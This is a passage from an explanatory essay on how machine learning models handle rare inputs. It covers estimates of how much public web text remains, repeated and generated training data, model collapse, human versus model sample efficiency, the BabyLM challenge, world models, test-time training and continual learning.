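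Wider use also brings new kinds of input. Closed freeway lanes became a problem for Waymo's driverless passenger service only after it expanded beyond surface streets. Hendrycks and colleagues expected something similar on a larger scale, and described rare road events as a preview of the harder problems that more complex environments would pose. For language models, Badhe and colleagues point out that the tail also changes on its own, because new events occur after a model's training data ends.

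Testing old and new models on the same inputs helps separate real progress from a change in which inputs count as rare. Later networks did far better than AlexNet on Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet test set, although most of its images were not especially rare. GPT-3 was only slightly more accurate than a much smaller model on questions about PopQA's least popular subjects, but newer models may do better.

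A moving boundary cannot explain every case of slow progress. CIFAR-10 has kept the same ten classes and the same limit on pixel changes for years, and the best defended model still fails on about a quarter of attacked images. Image classifiers have also long been expected to recognise horses, yet the camera-trap model described at the start missed every horse in photographs from another collection.

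## Whether easily available data is running out

The preference for scale makes sense only if developers can keep finding more data. For language models, most of that data has been public text from the web, which is cheap to collect. If the supply stops growing, developers will lose their usual way of improving a model on rare inputs.

People who say that data is running out may mean that the total amount of text is finite, that good text is scarce, or that text about rare things is scarce. The total is finite, but no disclosed training set has come close to using it all. Good text is already scarce in most languages and in some specialised fields. Text about any particular rare thing is scarce no matter how much text there is in total.

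### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the stock of public human text and revised their estimate in 2024. They put Google's index at about 250 billion web pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token. Multiplying these figures gives

250 billion × 7,000 / 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Their published estimate, which allows for the uncertainty in each figure, is 510 trillion. They made similar estimates for a smaller and a larger collection:

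| Collection | Tokens | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | 130 trillion | 100 to 260 trillion |
| Pages that search engines index | 510 trillion | 130 to 2,100 trillion |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 trillion | 1,900 to 5,200 trillion |

Much of this text is of little use for training. Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could train on 10% to 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without much loss of performance. They then raised the total again because a model can train on the same text several times. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) put this "effective stock" at about 300 trillion tokens in a summary of the revision, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

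Training sets had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year, and the largest in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens. At that rate, the largest would reach 330 trillion in 2028. The researchers combined this trend with a projection of how much computation developers could afford. Their median date for using up the stock was also 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. The stock would run out sooner if developers trained smaller models on more text, which makes the models cheaper to run. With five times the usual ratio of tokens to parameters, it would run out in 2027.

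The 2022 version predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. The forecast moved by four years mainly because researchers learned that carefully filtered web pages could be better training data than books and scientific papers, and that repeating text did little harm. The forecast depends heavily on what counts as usable text, since it moved without anyone discovering a large new supply. Epoch AI, the research institute behind the estimate, still gave the 2024 figures on its page in May 2026.

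Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion in 2025. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, about 70% of them from a collection NVIDIA had made public. That total is probably typical. Vollmer (2026), in *Think Twice*, trained two small models on about 1 trillion tokens and calculated that this was a twelfth of the median for comparison models with disclosed figures. Several leading developers don't disclose how much data they use, so larger training sets may exist.

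These figures do not fit Elon Musk's claim, reported in TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'*, that AI training has used up "the cumulative sum of human knowledge". The case that good text is scarce is stronger. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists acute shortages of non-English text, high-quality code, and mathematical and medical text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) reports that filtering one large web collection leaves on the order of 100 million tokens for Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian. The training set for Motif 3 is about 125,000 times as large.

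### Training on the same text again

A developer who runs short of text can train on it more than once. Most large language models had made only one pass through their data when Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, to measure how repetition affects performance. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 178 billion different tokens, and another of the same size made four passes over 44 billion, for the same total. The second model's loss on new text was only 0.5% higher.

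They fitted a formula for the amount of fresh text, D′, that would be worth as much as the repeated text. If U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of passes after the first, then

D′ = U + 15U × (1 − e^(−R/15))

| Total passes | Equivalent amount of fresh text |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 × U |
| 4 | 3.7 × U |
| 16 | 10.5 × U |
| 40 | 14.9 × U |

Training on the same text four times is nearly as good as training once on four times as much text. After about 16 passes, each further pass helps much less, and no number of passes is better than a single pass over 16 times as much text. Even this limit overstates the benefit of very many passes, because models trained for 44 passes sometimes got worse partway through.

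Later measurements were less favourable to repetition. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found that a token in the second pass was worth 87% to 102% of a fresh one. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after about four to ten passes, depending on how many training tokens the model had per parameter, whereas Muennighoff and colleagues' formula puts that point at about 25 passes. On a fixed body of text, the best number of passes fell as models grew, from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. These models were small and all used one training recipe, so the exact numbers may not apply to the largest models.

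A developer could repeat only the documents about rare subjects, but this might make the model worse overall. Chai and Xiong found that for the same total amounts of unique and repeated text, concentrating the repeats on fewer samples raised the loss. They measured the average loss on new text, so a model trained this way might still do better on the repeated subjects. Repetition cannot help with a subject that the text never mentions.

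### Using more computation on fixed data

Web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computation used for pretraining has grown fourfold a year, according to Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They therefore asked how good a model could become with fixed data and unlimited computation. Their main experiments used only 200 million tokens of web text.

With the standard recipe, making the model larger or adding passes over the training text eventually made it worse, because it fitted that text too closely. It helped to use much stronger weight decay, which pulls the model's parameters towards zero during training. The best setting for the larger models was about 30 times the usual one. It also helped to use an ensemble, which means training several models from different random starting points and averaging their outputs.

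Kim and colleagues extrapolated their results to estimate the loss each approach would reach with unlimited computation. Enlarging a single model with strong weight decay would bring the loss to 3.43, and adding more 300-million-parameter models to an ensemble would bring it to 3.27. Combining larger models with larger ensembles did better still, and the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to match it. On mathematical text, an ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens beat standard training on 73 billion, which the researchers count as a 17.5-fold reduction in data.

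Running an ensemble takes a lot of computation, but a developer can train one small model to imitate it. A model with 300 million parameters kept 83% of the gain from an ensemble of eight models of that size. The fivefold saving in data is less certain than the results on mathematics, because it is an extrapolation to unlimited computation. The researchers predict that the saving will persist with more data, but their experiments used 200 million tokens, a tiny fraction of a modern training set.

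Other researchers have changed what the model has to predict. A diffusion language model learns to fill in tokens hidden at random positions instead of always predicting the next token, so each pass over a sentence gives it a different exercise. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) found that diffusion models started out worse than next-token models but overtook them after enough passes over limited data. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, saw the same with about 150 passes over 10 billion tokens of Python code.

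Researchers disagree about why diffusion language models learn more from limited data than ordinary models do. Ni and colleagues say that adding noise to an ordinary model's training narrows the gap without closing it. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of the gain to randomly hiding tokens, and reports that ordinary models can match it with dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and weight decay. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) hid some of an ordinary model's input and estimated that this helped as much as having about 1.3 times as much unique data.

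These studies measured their data savings by average loss or general benchmarks, and the savings may not carry over to rare inputs. Feldman showed that a learner often has to memorise rare examples, and strong weight decay makes this harder. A similar penalty hurt Zhou and colleagues' networks on new combinations of rare pictures. Ensembles may avoid some of this harm. Kim and colleagues found that large ensembles worked best when each member had less weight decay and more passes over the data than the best single model, so each member fitted its training text more closely.

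### How rare kinds disappear from generated data

Models can also generate new training data in any quantity. The main worry is that a model trained on another model's output will lose the tail of the distribution. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) describes how this happens over successive generations of models and calls it model collapse.

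Suppose a collection has 100 animal photographs, of which 90 show cows, 9 show deer and 1 shows a horse. A generator learns these proportions perfectly and produces 100 new photographs at random. A second generator learns only from those, and so on. The chance that the first batch contains no horse is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the second generator gives horses a probability of zero, and no later generator can produce one.

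| Kind | Original share | Chance of being lost after one round | Chance of being lost after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 1% | 37% | 84% |
| Deer | 9% | 0.01% | about 20% |
| Cow | 90% | practically zero | practically zero |

Each batch still contains one horse on average, but chance moves the number up and down, and a kind that starts at one can easily drop to zero. If the process continues long enough, only one kind will remain, most likely cows. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) calculates that in a simple model of this type, the time until a word disappears is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text. Common words can therefore last very long after words that occurred only once have gone.

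Real generators make the loss worse when they favour probable outputs. Shumailov and colleagues adapted a small language model to Wikipedia articles, had it write a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Perplexity on real articles was 34 after training on real text and 20 to 28 points worse after training on generated text. The damage was minor when they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round. They generated the text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, so the experiment probably removed rare wording faster than random sampling would have.

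### Adding generated data instead of replacing real data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers do not throw away their old data each time they train a model. They trained small language models on children's stories, then trained later models on stories the earlier ones had generated. The loss on real test stories rose with every round when each model's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed the same or fell when the new stories were added to the originals and all earlier generations.

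The difference came from keeping the original data, not just from the larger size of the accumulated datasets. When the researchers trained models on purely generated datasets of the same growing size, the models still got worse, though more slowly.

They also proved a version of this result for a linear model. If each round replaces the data, every round adds about the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If the data accumulate, the error added in round i is proportional to 1/i². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65, so the total error is bounded.

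In the photograph example, keeping the original collection ensures that the horse never disappears, but adding ten thousand generated photographs doesn't show what other horses look like. A bounded average error can also hide losses in the tail. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model that generated faces, accumulating data greatly slowed the decline, and the faces still varied in major ways such as gender. But the model seemed to stop producing less common details such as glasses and accessories. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that models trained on accumulated generated data end up worse than models trained on real data alone.

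Generated text is now common on the web. The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that more than a third of the web pages published since ChatGPT's release show signs of AI authorship. The figure is second-hand, and such signs do not prove that a model wrote the page. Text written before 2022 remains in archives, so the greater risk is to knowledge of recent and obscure events, which older text does not cover. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes research in which adding new real data in every round of training also prevented collapse, but this requires a way to tell which new data is real.

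### When generated data can add information

Developers often use generated data deliberately, and it can help. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) tested models that rewrote web pages in other formats, such as teaching material. Mixing the rewritten text with ordinary text improved results at every share from 10% to 90%, with the best results between 60% and 80%. The original web text was still needed for common sense and variety of language. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) found that rewriting text improved even ensembles, but training on text that a model generated from its own knowledge did not.

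Rewriting training text might help a model learn rare facts, because each fact then appears in several wordings. But it adds no evidence. If the only page about a village gives the wrong founding date, twenty versions of that page will contain the same error.

Checking generated data adds information. Suppose a model solves a rare type of equation correctly once in 1,000 attempts. A developer can let it make 10,000 attempts, have a program check the answers, and keep the ten or so that are right. The next model then trains on correct solutions that the first could not have identified by itself. Villalobos and colleagues note that generated data has worked best in mathematics, programming and games, where checking is relatively easy. A program called AlphaGeometry, for example, learned entirely from generated geometry problems. But a program can check an obscure person's birthday only against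 a record of it, and a developer who has that record can train on it directly.

A simulator can produce data about events nobody has recorded, because its rules determine what follows from an action. The data are only as accurate as those rules. Driving simulators, for example, may get flooded roads wrong.

Developers can also use a generator to produce rare cases. If one street scene in a million shows a stop sign printed on a shirt, a developer can request a thousand of them and make the combination common in training. This works when the generator has already learned the parts and how they fit together. The generator cannot show what a rare snake looks like if its training data had no examples of one. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) points out that generated content tends to leave out rare content, so a developer who wants such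 cases has to know which ones to request.

### Private text, books and video

A great deal of text is outside the public web. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around 1,000 trillion tokens. Adding them to the indexed web would postpone the limit by only about a year and a half, because training sets had been more than doubling every year. Using private messages would also seriously violate people's privacy, and no single developer is likely to get all of the text because several competing companies control it.

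Video and images would not postpone the limit for long either. The researchers estimate that the stock of video is equivalent to 1,350 trillion text tokens and the stock of images to 300 trillion. Scientific collections such as genome data are much larger, but it is unclear how much they would teach a model about language.

AI companies have been buying used books in bulk. TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a Chinese trade report from July 2026, describes orders of 1,000 to a million copies. At 100,000 words each, a million different books contain about 125 billion tokens, or 1% of the Motif 3 training set. The purchases therefore add little to the total amount of training data, but an out-of-print local history may contain facts that aren't on any web page.

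Conversations with users are another source of data, and may be especially useful for the tail because they show which unusual questions people ask. But the answers in them are the model's own generated text, so the developer still needs corrections from users or experts. Systems might also learn from acting in the world, which raises separate problems.

Paying people to write is too expensive a way to enlarge the total supply of text, but it could help fill a particular gap. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing all day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. By the same arithmetic, a thousand people writing at a tenth of that speed would produce 700 million words a year, several times the filtered web text available for Basque.

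### What a shortage would mean for rare inputs

Training on all the remaining public text might not improve accuracy on rare facts very much. By the estimates above, the indexed web contains about 50 to 200 trillion usable tokens, not counting repetition, or 4 to 16 times as many as Motif 3 trained on. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy rose by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in the number of relevant documents. If mentions of a rare fact grew in proportion to the text, training on all of it would raise accuracy by about 6 to 12 points. Newer models may learn more from each document than the 2022 model in that study, but they would still make errors on rare facts.

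A shortage of web text would not end progress. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that developers could keep improving models for a while by adding parameters without adding data, although the gains would level off. Developers could also keep using retrieval for rare facts. It would change little for self-driving cars, because recordings of rare road events have always been hard to obtain.

A shortage of easily available data might lead companies to spend more on rare inputs. Villalobos and colleagues observe that leading laboratories spend far more on computation than on data, and they expect this to reverse if data becomes the bottleneck. A company that has to pay for every new document has a reason to choose documents its model can learn something new from, whereas downloading the web mostly gives it more of what it already has.

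## Proposals for a different way of learning

Some researchers want to change the learning method so that models learn more from each example, which would make a shortage of data matter less. They argue that present methods need too much data to learn rare kinds of input, that the supply of data is limited, and that people learn from far fewer examples. If all three claims are true, a better method exists, because brains already use one.

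### Sutskever's argument

The best-known proposal comes from Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence. In December 2024 he told NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, that AI was approaching "peak data". According to The Decoder, he gave the reason that "we have but one internet" and compared training data to fossil fuel. He also showed a graph of brain weight against body weight on which early humans and their relatives follow a steeper line than other mammals. He took this as a sign that biology had found a different way to scale.

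Sutskever went further in a November 2025 interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever*. He said companies liked scaling because more data and computation reliably improved their models, while research might produce nothing. But he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. The most basic problem, in his view, is that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

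Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are more like the first, which could explain why they do well on hard tests but sometimes introduce a second bug when fixing one, then bring back the first when fixing the second.

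In the interview, Sutskever offered a diagnosis but did not say what the better method is, so other researchers cannot test it. He said he had opinions about it but circumstances made them hard to discuss. His company had raised $3 billion to pursue its own ideas, so he has a commercial interest in both making the claim and keeping his ideas secret.

*The Extrapolation Problem*, a forum post from the time of GPT-3, had already made the same diagnosis, arguing that more data could not fix poor sample efficiency. It proposed testing whether a model trained only on text from 1930 or earlier could design a transistor. It suggested neural ordinary differential equations, a type of network that treats its layers as one continuous process, as a possible solution. One commenter replied that these had not produced record results, and that pretraining alone might teach a model good assumptions. Neural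 ordinary differential equations did not replace ordinary networks, but the gap between people and models can be real even if this way of closing it fails.

The first two premises are partly true. Ordinary training needs a lot of data for rare kinds of input, but a long tail would slow learning even for a lookup table. Public text is finite, although developers have not yet used it all, and data from simulators or checked attempts has no such limit. The third premise needs more examination.

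### Do people need less data?

In a 2026 essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person takes in about 2,000 words an hour, or 200 million by adulthood. He says leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, "close to a million fold" more. Alibaba disclosed 36 trillion training tokens for Qwen3, which is about 180,000 times Patel's figure for a person. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) give a lower ratio of 1,000 to 10,000, partly because they describe typical models from 2023. They estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13.

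These ratios compare learners with different knowledge. A large model's training data also covers case law, organic chemistry and dozens of languages. Sutskever acknowledges that a 15-year-old has much less knowledge than a model, but says the teenager's knowledge is deeper. A fair measure of sample efficiency would compare how much data a person and a model each need to reach the same level at the same task.

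Driving looks like such a task. Patel says a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even if the previous 16 years count as training, he estimates that Waymo and Tesla needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. The ratio depends on what counts as data. A 16-year-old has been awake for about 93,000 hours. At 25 miles per hour, Waymo's 221 million driverless miles would take 8.8 million hours, about 95 times as long. A larger ratio would have to include other data, such as simulated driving.

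A teenager with 20 hours of practice is not yet a good driver, and new drivers crash much more often than experienced ones. The comparison with teenagers shows that people learn ordinary driving quickly, but it is weak evidence of how they handle rare events. Five other vehicles passed the same stopped school bus as the Waymo car in Austin.

### Evolution, eyes and ears

One objection is that people don't start from nothing, because evolution has already shaped their brains. Patel replies that the genome is too small to store the equivalent of a trained model. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, while *AI Learning Efficiency*, a page from Wellesley College, gives about 700 megabytes. The lower figure is the better measure of information, because the genome has about 3 billion letters and each of the four possible letters can be stored in two bits, which comes to about 750 megabytes. According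 to the Wellesley page, even a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters needs about 12 gigabytes of memory.

So evolution cannot have supplied the equivalent of a large model's parameters, but it could have supplied a good learning rule, a useful arrangement of brain areas, or an interest in faces and moving objects. A small amount of such information could save a lot of experience. Sutskever accepts that evolution could have helped in this way with vision, hearing and movement, and recalls that at five he could recognise cars well enough to drive. He thinks evolution explains much less about mathematics and programming, which are too recent for people to have evolved an ability to learn them. This is reasonable, though people may learn mathematics using much older abilities, such as judging quantity and space.

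*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018) shows how much prior knowledge can matter. Dubey and colleagues changed the appearance of objects in a simple game so that players could no longer guess what the objects did. In one version, people's finishing time rose from about two minutes to more than 20. Much of the players' speed had come from what they already knew about things like ladders and keys. The experiment did not show how much of that knowledge was inherited rather than learned.

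In *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, the linguists van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro propose that training a language model is more like sped-up evolution than like learning. On that view, the fair comparison is between an educated person and a pretrained model, each learning something new. Patel argues that models still do badly by that comparison. He says each new skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write examples and marking schemes, and that a model may attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times. A programmer learning another language doesn't need a hundred teachers. This is the strongest of his comparisons because both learners start with broad knowledge, but it relies on job advertisements and general descriptions of training, not on a controlled experiment.

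Another objection is that children learn from years of sights and sounds as well as words. Using a rough conversion, Patel estimates that this sensory input would raise a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, still far less than a model's. He also points out that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as others despite receiving much less sensory data. This shows that no one sense is essential, but a blind child still learns from touch, sound and movement.

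### Would a bigger model be enough?

Larger models learn more from the same data, and the brain has about 100 trillion connections, perhaps 20 times as many as a leading model has parameters. Patel uses the Chinchilla formula to argue that size cannot close the gap. In that formula, the avoidable loss is the sum of a parameter term and a data term:

A/N^α + B/D^β

If a developer has divided a fixed amount of computation in the best way between model size and data, the parameter term is β/α times the data term. With the usual values of 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, that is 0.82 times. An infinitely large model would have no parameter term at all. The data term could then grow to 1.82 times its old size without raising the total loss. The amount of data could therefore fall by a factor of

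1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

Patel rounds the eightfold saving up to about tenfold. People appear to be at least hundreds of times more efficient than models, so a saving of this size would not close the gap.

The calculation applies to only one training recipe. Changing the recipe can also help, but the reductions Kim and colleagues found are still far smaller than a thousandfold.

### What BabyLM has measured

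The BabyLM challenge tests sample efficiency directly. Since 2023, teams have competed to train the best language model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller contest. The organisers supply a collection that includes speech to children, film subtitles, children's books and simple encyclopedia articles.

Three kinds of test determined most of the 2023 result. BLiMP gives the model two nearly identical sentences, one ungrammatical, and checks which one it assigns a higher probability. GLUE tests understanding after extra training on each task, for example by asking whether one sentence follows from another. MSGS tests which kind of rule a model tends to learn when its training data fits more than one. Suppose every training sentence labeled 1 contains both an adjective and the word "the", and every sentence labeled 0 contains neither. The model then has to label "A big dog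 barked", which has an adjective but no "the". If it answers 1, it has learned the adjective rule, which earns a higher score on the test.

| Model | Training text | BLiMP | GLUE | MSGS | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 2 trillion tokens | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| ELC-BERT, the winner | 100 million words | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.74 |
| ELC-BERT, smaller contest | 10 million words | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.66 |
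| Best standard model | 100 million words | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.13 | 0.60 |

The winner beat Llama 2, which had trained on about 20,000 times as much text, and came within about three points of human performance on BLiMP. So learning grammar does not require trillions of words. But the overall win depended on MSGS, which made up a fifth of the score. The winner's lead on MSGS added about 0.04 to its total, more than its overall lead over Llama 2.

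The results also provide almost no evidence about rare words, because Warstadt and colleagues removed every test example containing a word that appeared fewer than twice in the 10-million-word collection. This was fair to the contestants, since a model cannot learn a word it has never seen, but it excluded many of the inputs for which sample efficiency matters most.

Progress since then has been uneven. In 2025 the organisers limited models to ten passes over the data, because a child does not hear the same sentence hundreds of times. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that the best new entry in the 100-million-word contest scored 58.4 on the language tests, while a standard model based on the previous year's winner scored 63.0. In the smaller contest, the best entry beat the standard models by one point. Ordering the training text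 by difficulty was again popular but was not among the most effective approaches.

Adding pictures did not help either. According to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), no entry trained on images and text beat the organisers' own models. This does not show that sensory input is useless to a child, because few teams tried and the organisers supplied images in a processed form that may have held the models back.

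Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, found that small models trained on realistic children's input generally remain below human level on tests of syntax, and that such input has mixed effects on scores. Even ten passes over 100 million words give a model far more exposure than a child gets, and one winning entry took only about a tenth of its text from speech addressed to children.

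In *Qwenfant*, Edman and Fraser (2026) trained a small model that beat the standard one by 11 points in a contest covering English, Dutch and Chinese, and was in first place when they submitted it. They had a large language model summarise and translate the English training text. The small model saw few words, but its gain came partly from the knowledge of the large model, which had learned from far more text. The gain therefore does not show that training from scratch has become that much more efficient.

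Unlike larger models, BabyLM models also lack reliable in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its input without changing its parameters. Charpentier and colleagues found that 100 million words were too few for this ability, and they cite evidence that the necessary mechanism develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A model may therefore need to train on a lot of data before it can learn a task from a few examples.

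### Learning from experience

In the 2025 paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed that agents (systems that take actions over many steps) should learn mainly from the results of their actions. An agent would learn continuously over months or years. Its rewards would come from measurable outcomes, such as a student's exam results, instead of a person's opinion of its answer.

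Many researchers took Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* as support for larger language models, but Sutton is less sure that these models are an example of the lesson. Slides by Rogers (2026) quote him as saying that the models use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". An agent that learned from its own actions would not depend on human text.

Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by trial and error, using a program that checked each step. In 2024 it was part of a system that reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof shows that experience can supply data that people never wrote, at least where a program can check the result.

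Agents are attractive for tail inputs because they can investigate unfamiliar things. An image classifier depends on a developer to find photographs of a rare snake, whereas an agent could look for the snake and photograph it from several sides.

Learning this way can be slow. In the usual form of reinforcement learning, Sutskever says, a model may take hundreds of thousands of steps before it gets a grade, which then applies to every step. If the model solves a task once in 1,000 attempts, a batch of 100 attempts has a 90% chance of containing no success to learn from. A value function can speed up learning by estimating how well an attempt is going before it ends. A chess player who loses a piece for nothing can tell that the move was bad without finishing the game. Sutskever suspects that emotions do something similar for people. He recalls reading about a man who lost his emotions after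 brain damage and could still solve puzzles but took hours to choose his socks.

The BabyLM organisers tried a small version of learning by interaction in 2025. In the winning entry, a small model wrote continuations of stories and a larger one scored them. The entry averaged 37.6 across the tests, compared with 37.3 for the organisers' own interactive model. No interactive entry beat the models trained only on text. This is only weak evidence against Silver and Sutton's proposal, because they have in mind learning from real-world outcomes rather than from a language model's scores.

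The larger problem is that experience has a long tail too. Suppose an event happens once in 10,000 hours of operation. One agent working day and night would meet it less than once a year. If 10,000 copies shared what they learned, they would meet it 24 times a day, an advantage people don't have. But if the event happened once in 100 million hours, even the 10,000 copies would wait more than a year for it on average.

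As an agent improves, it also has fewer chances to learn about failure. A car that keeps a safe distance rarely has a near miss, so its recordings contain few examples of how to recover from one. When a rare event is harmful, someone may get hurt before the agent has an example to learn from. Simulation avoids the harm but covers only events that the simulator can produce.

### Predicting the results of an action

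Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, argues that systems need a world model that predicts the results of their actions. People know that driving off a cliff is dangerous without having tried it. A system with a good world model could likewise reject an action it had never tried.

Video generators such as Wayve's GAIA-1 predict what a camera will see. LeCun thinks this wastes effort on details that nobody can predict, such as the movement of every leaf. In a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he proposed predicting a summary instead. An encoder E turns the current scene x and the later scene y into vectors, and a predictor P estimates the second vector from the first and the action a. Training reduces the difference:

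loss = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

An encoder could make this loss zero by giving every scene the same vector, so training needs another rule to prevent that. Once trained, the system can compare several possible actions and choose the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal.

Meta tested the approach in 2025 with a model named V-JEPA 2. The company trained it first on more than a million hours of internet video without action labels, then on fewer than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. Robots using the model could then pick up objects and put them somewhere else in two laboratories that were absent from the training data. Meta reported success rates of 65% to 80% with unfamiliar objects. The model needed little robot data to work in a new place, but the tasks were simple and it still needed a huge amount of video.

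Video games provide evidence that world models can help programs learn from less data. In 2021, a program called EfficientZero learned to predict the results of its moves and used the predictions to plan. After two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, its median score was slightly above that of human testers. EfficientZero nearly matched the performance of a well-known 2015 program with one five-hundredth of the data.

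None of these experiments measured accuracy on rare events. There is reason to expect poor accuracy on them, because a world model is usually trained to minimize average loss too. If a patch of ice affects one scene in a million, the encoder can leave it out of its summary with almost no increase in average loss, and the planner will then never take it into account. Planning can help with a new combination of familiar causes, but only if the model has learned those causes correctly.

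### Updating a model while it is in use

A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. In test-time training, the model adjusts them for each new input before it answers. Sun and colleagues described one version in 2020, in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*. The difficulty is that a new photograph comes without a label, so the model needs another exercise that has a known answer. They chose rotation. A program can turn any picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and ask the model which it was. The algorithm works as follows:

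1. Build a network whose early layers feed two separate outputs, one for the class of object and one for the rotation.
2. Train the network on both tasks with ordinary labelled photographs.
3. When a new photograph x arrives, make several altered copies of it and rotate them.
4. Adjust the shared layers θ to reduce the rotation loss on those copies: θ′ = θ − η × (slope of the rotation loss at θ), where η is the size of the step.
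5. Classify the original photograph with the adjusted layers θ′.
6. Return to the original θ before the next photograph, or keep θ′ if later photographs are likely to come from the same setting.

If a classifier trained on clear photographs receives a foggy one, the rotation exercise trains the shared layers a little to find shapes in fog. The classifier can then use the improved features.

On a newly collected test set for CIFAR-10, an ordinary network had an error rate of 17.4%. Adding the rotation task during training reduced it to 16.7%, and updating the network for each test image reduced it by another 0.8 points, to 15.9%. The method works only if the added task and the main task need similar features. Learning which way up a picture is may help with photographs of foggy streets but not with microscope slides, which have no right way up.

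Language models can use the same idea to learn from a few examples. In 2024, Akyürek and colleagues applied it to ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which a system must work out the rule connecting a few pairs of coloured grids. For each puzzle, their program created exercises by hiding one example pair for the model to predict from the others, and created more by rotating and recolouring the grids. It trained a small set of extra parameters on these exercises and discarded them after the puzzle. A model with 8 billion parameters solved 53% of the public test puzzles, and in some comparisons the training made accuracy up to six times as high. This is good evidence that learning from a handful of examples does not always require a new kind of network. But the method relied on the several correct answers supplied with each puzzle, and a self-driving car has no such answers when it meets a strange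 arrangement of cones.

In continual learning, a model keeps the kind of updates that test-time training usually discards. Sutskever thinks this matters more than knowing everything in advance. He imagines a system like a very capable 15-year-old who knows little at first but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor on the job.

The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills because new examples change the parameters those skills depend on. In 1989, McCloskey and Cohen taught a network to add one to other numbers, then taught it to add two, and it soon lost the ability to add one.

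One remedy is elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017. It makes important parameters harder to change:

loss = (loss on new data) + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the old value of parameter i, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Fᵢ measures how strongly the parameter affected the model's predictions on the old data. Because Fᵢ is an average, a parameter that matters only for one input in 100,000 gets a very low Fᵢ, and new training can overwrite it almost freely.

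Replay, which mixes stored old examples into the new training, has a similar weakness. Suppose a developer keeps a random 1,000 out of a million examples. A kind of input with 100 examples in the original data has a 90% chance of being missing from the stored set. The developer could deliberately keep rare examples, but would first have to know which ones were rare.

Continual learning also brings back the problem of telling a rare case from a mistake. When a single user corrects a model, the correction may be a valuable exception, an error or an attack. Testing becomes harder too, because a model that changes every day may no longer behave like the one the developer tested.

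### The case for the current recipe

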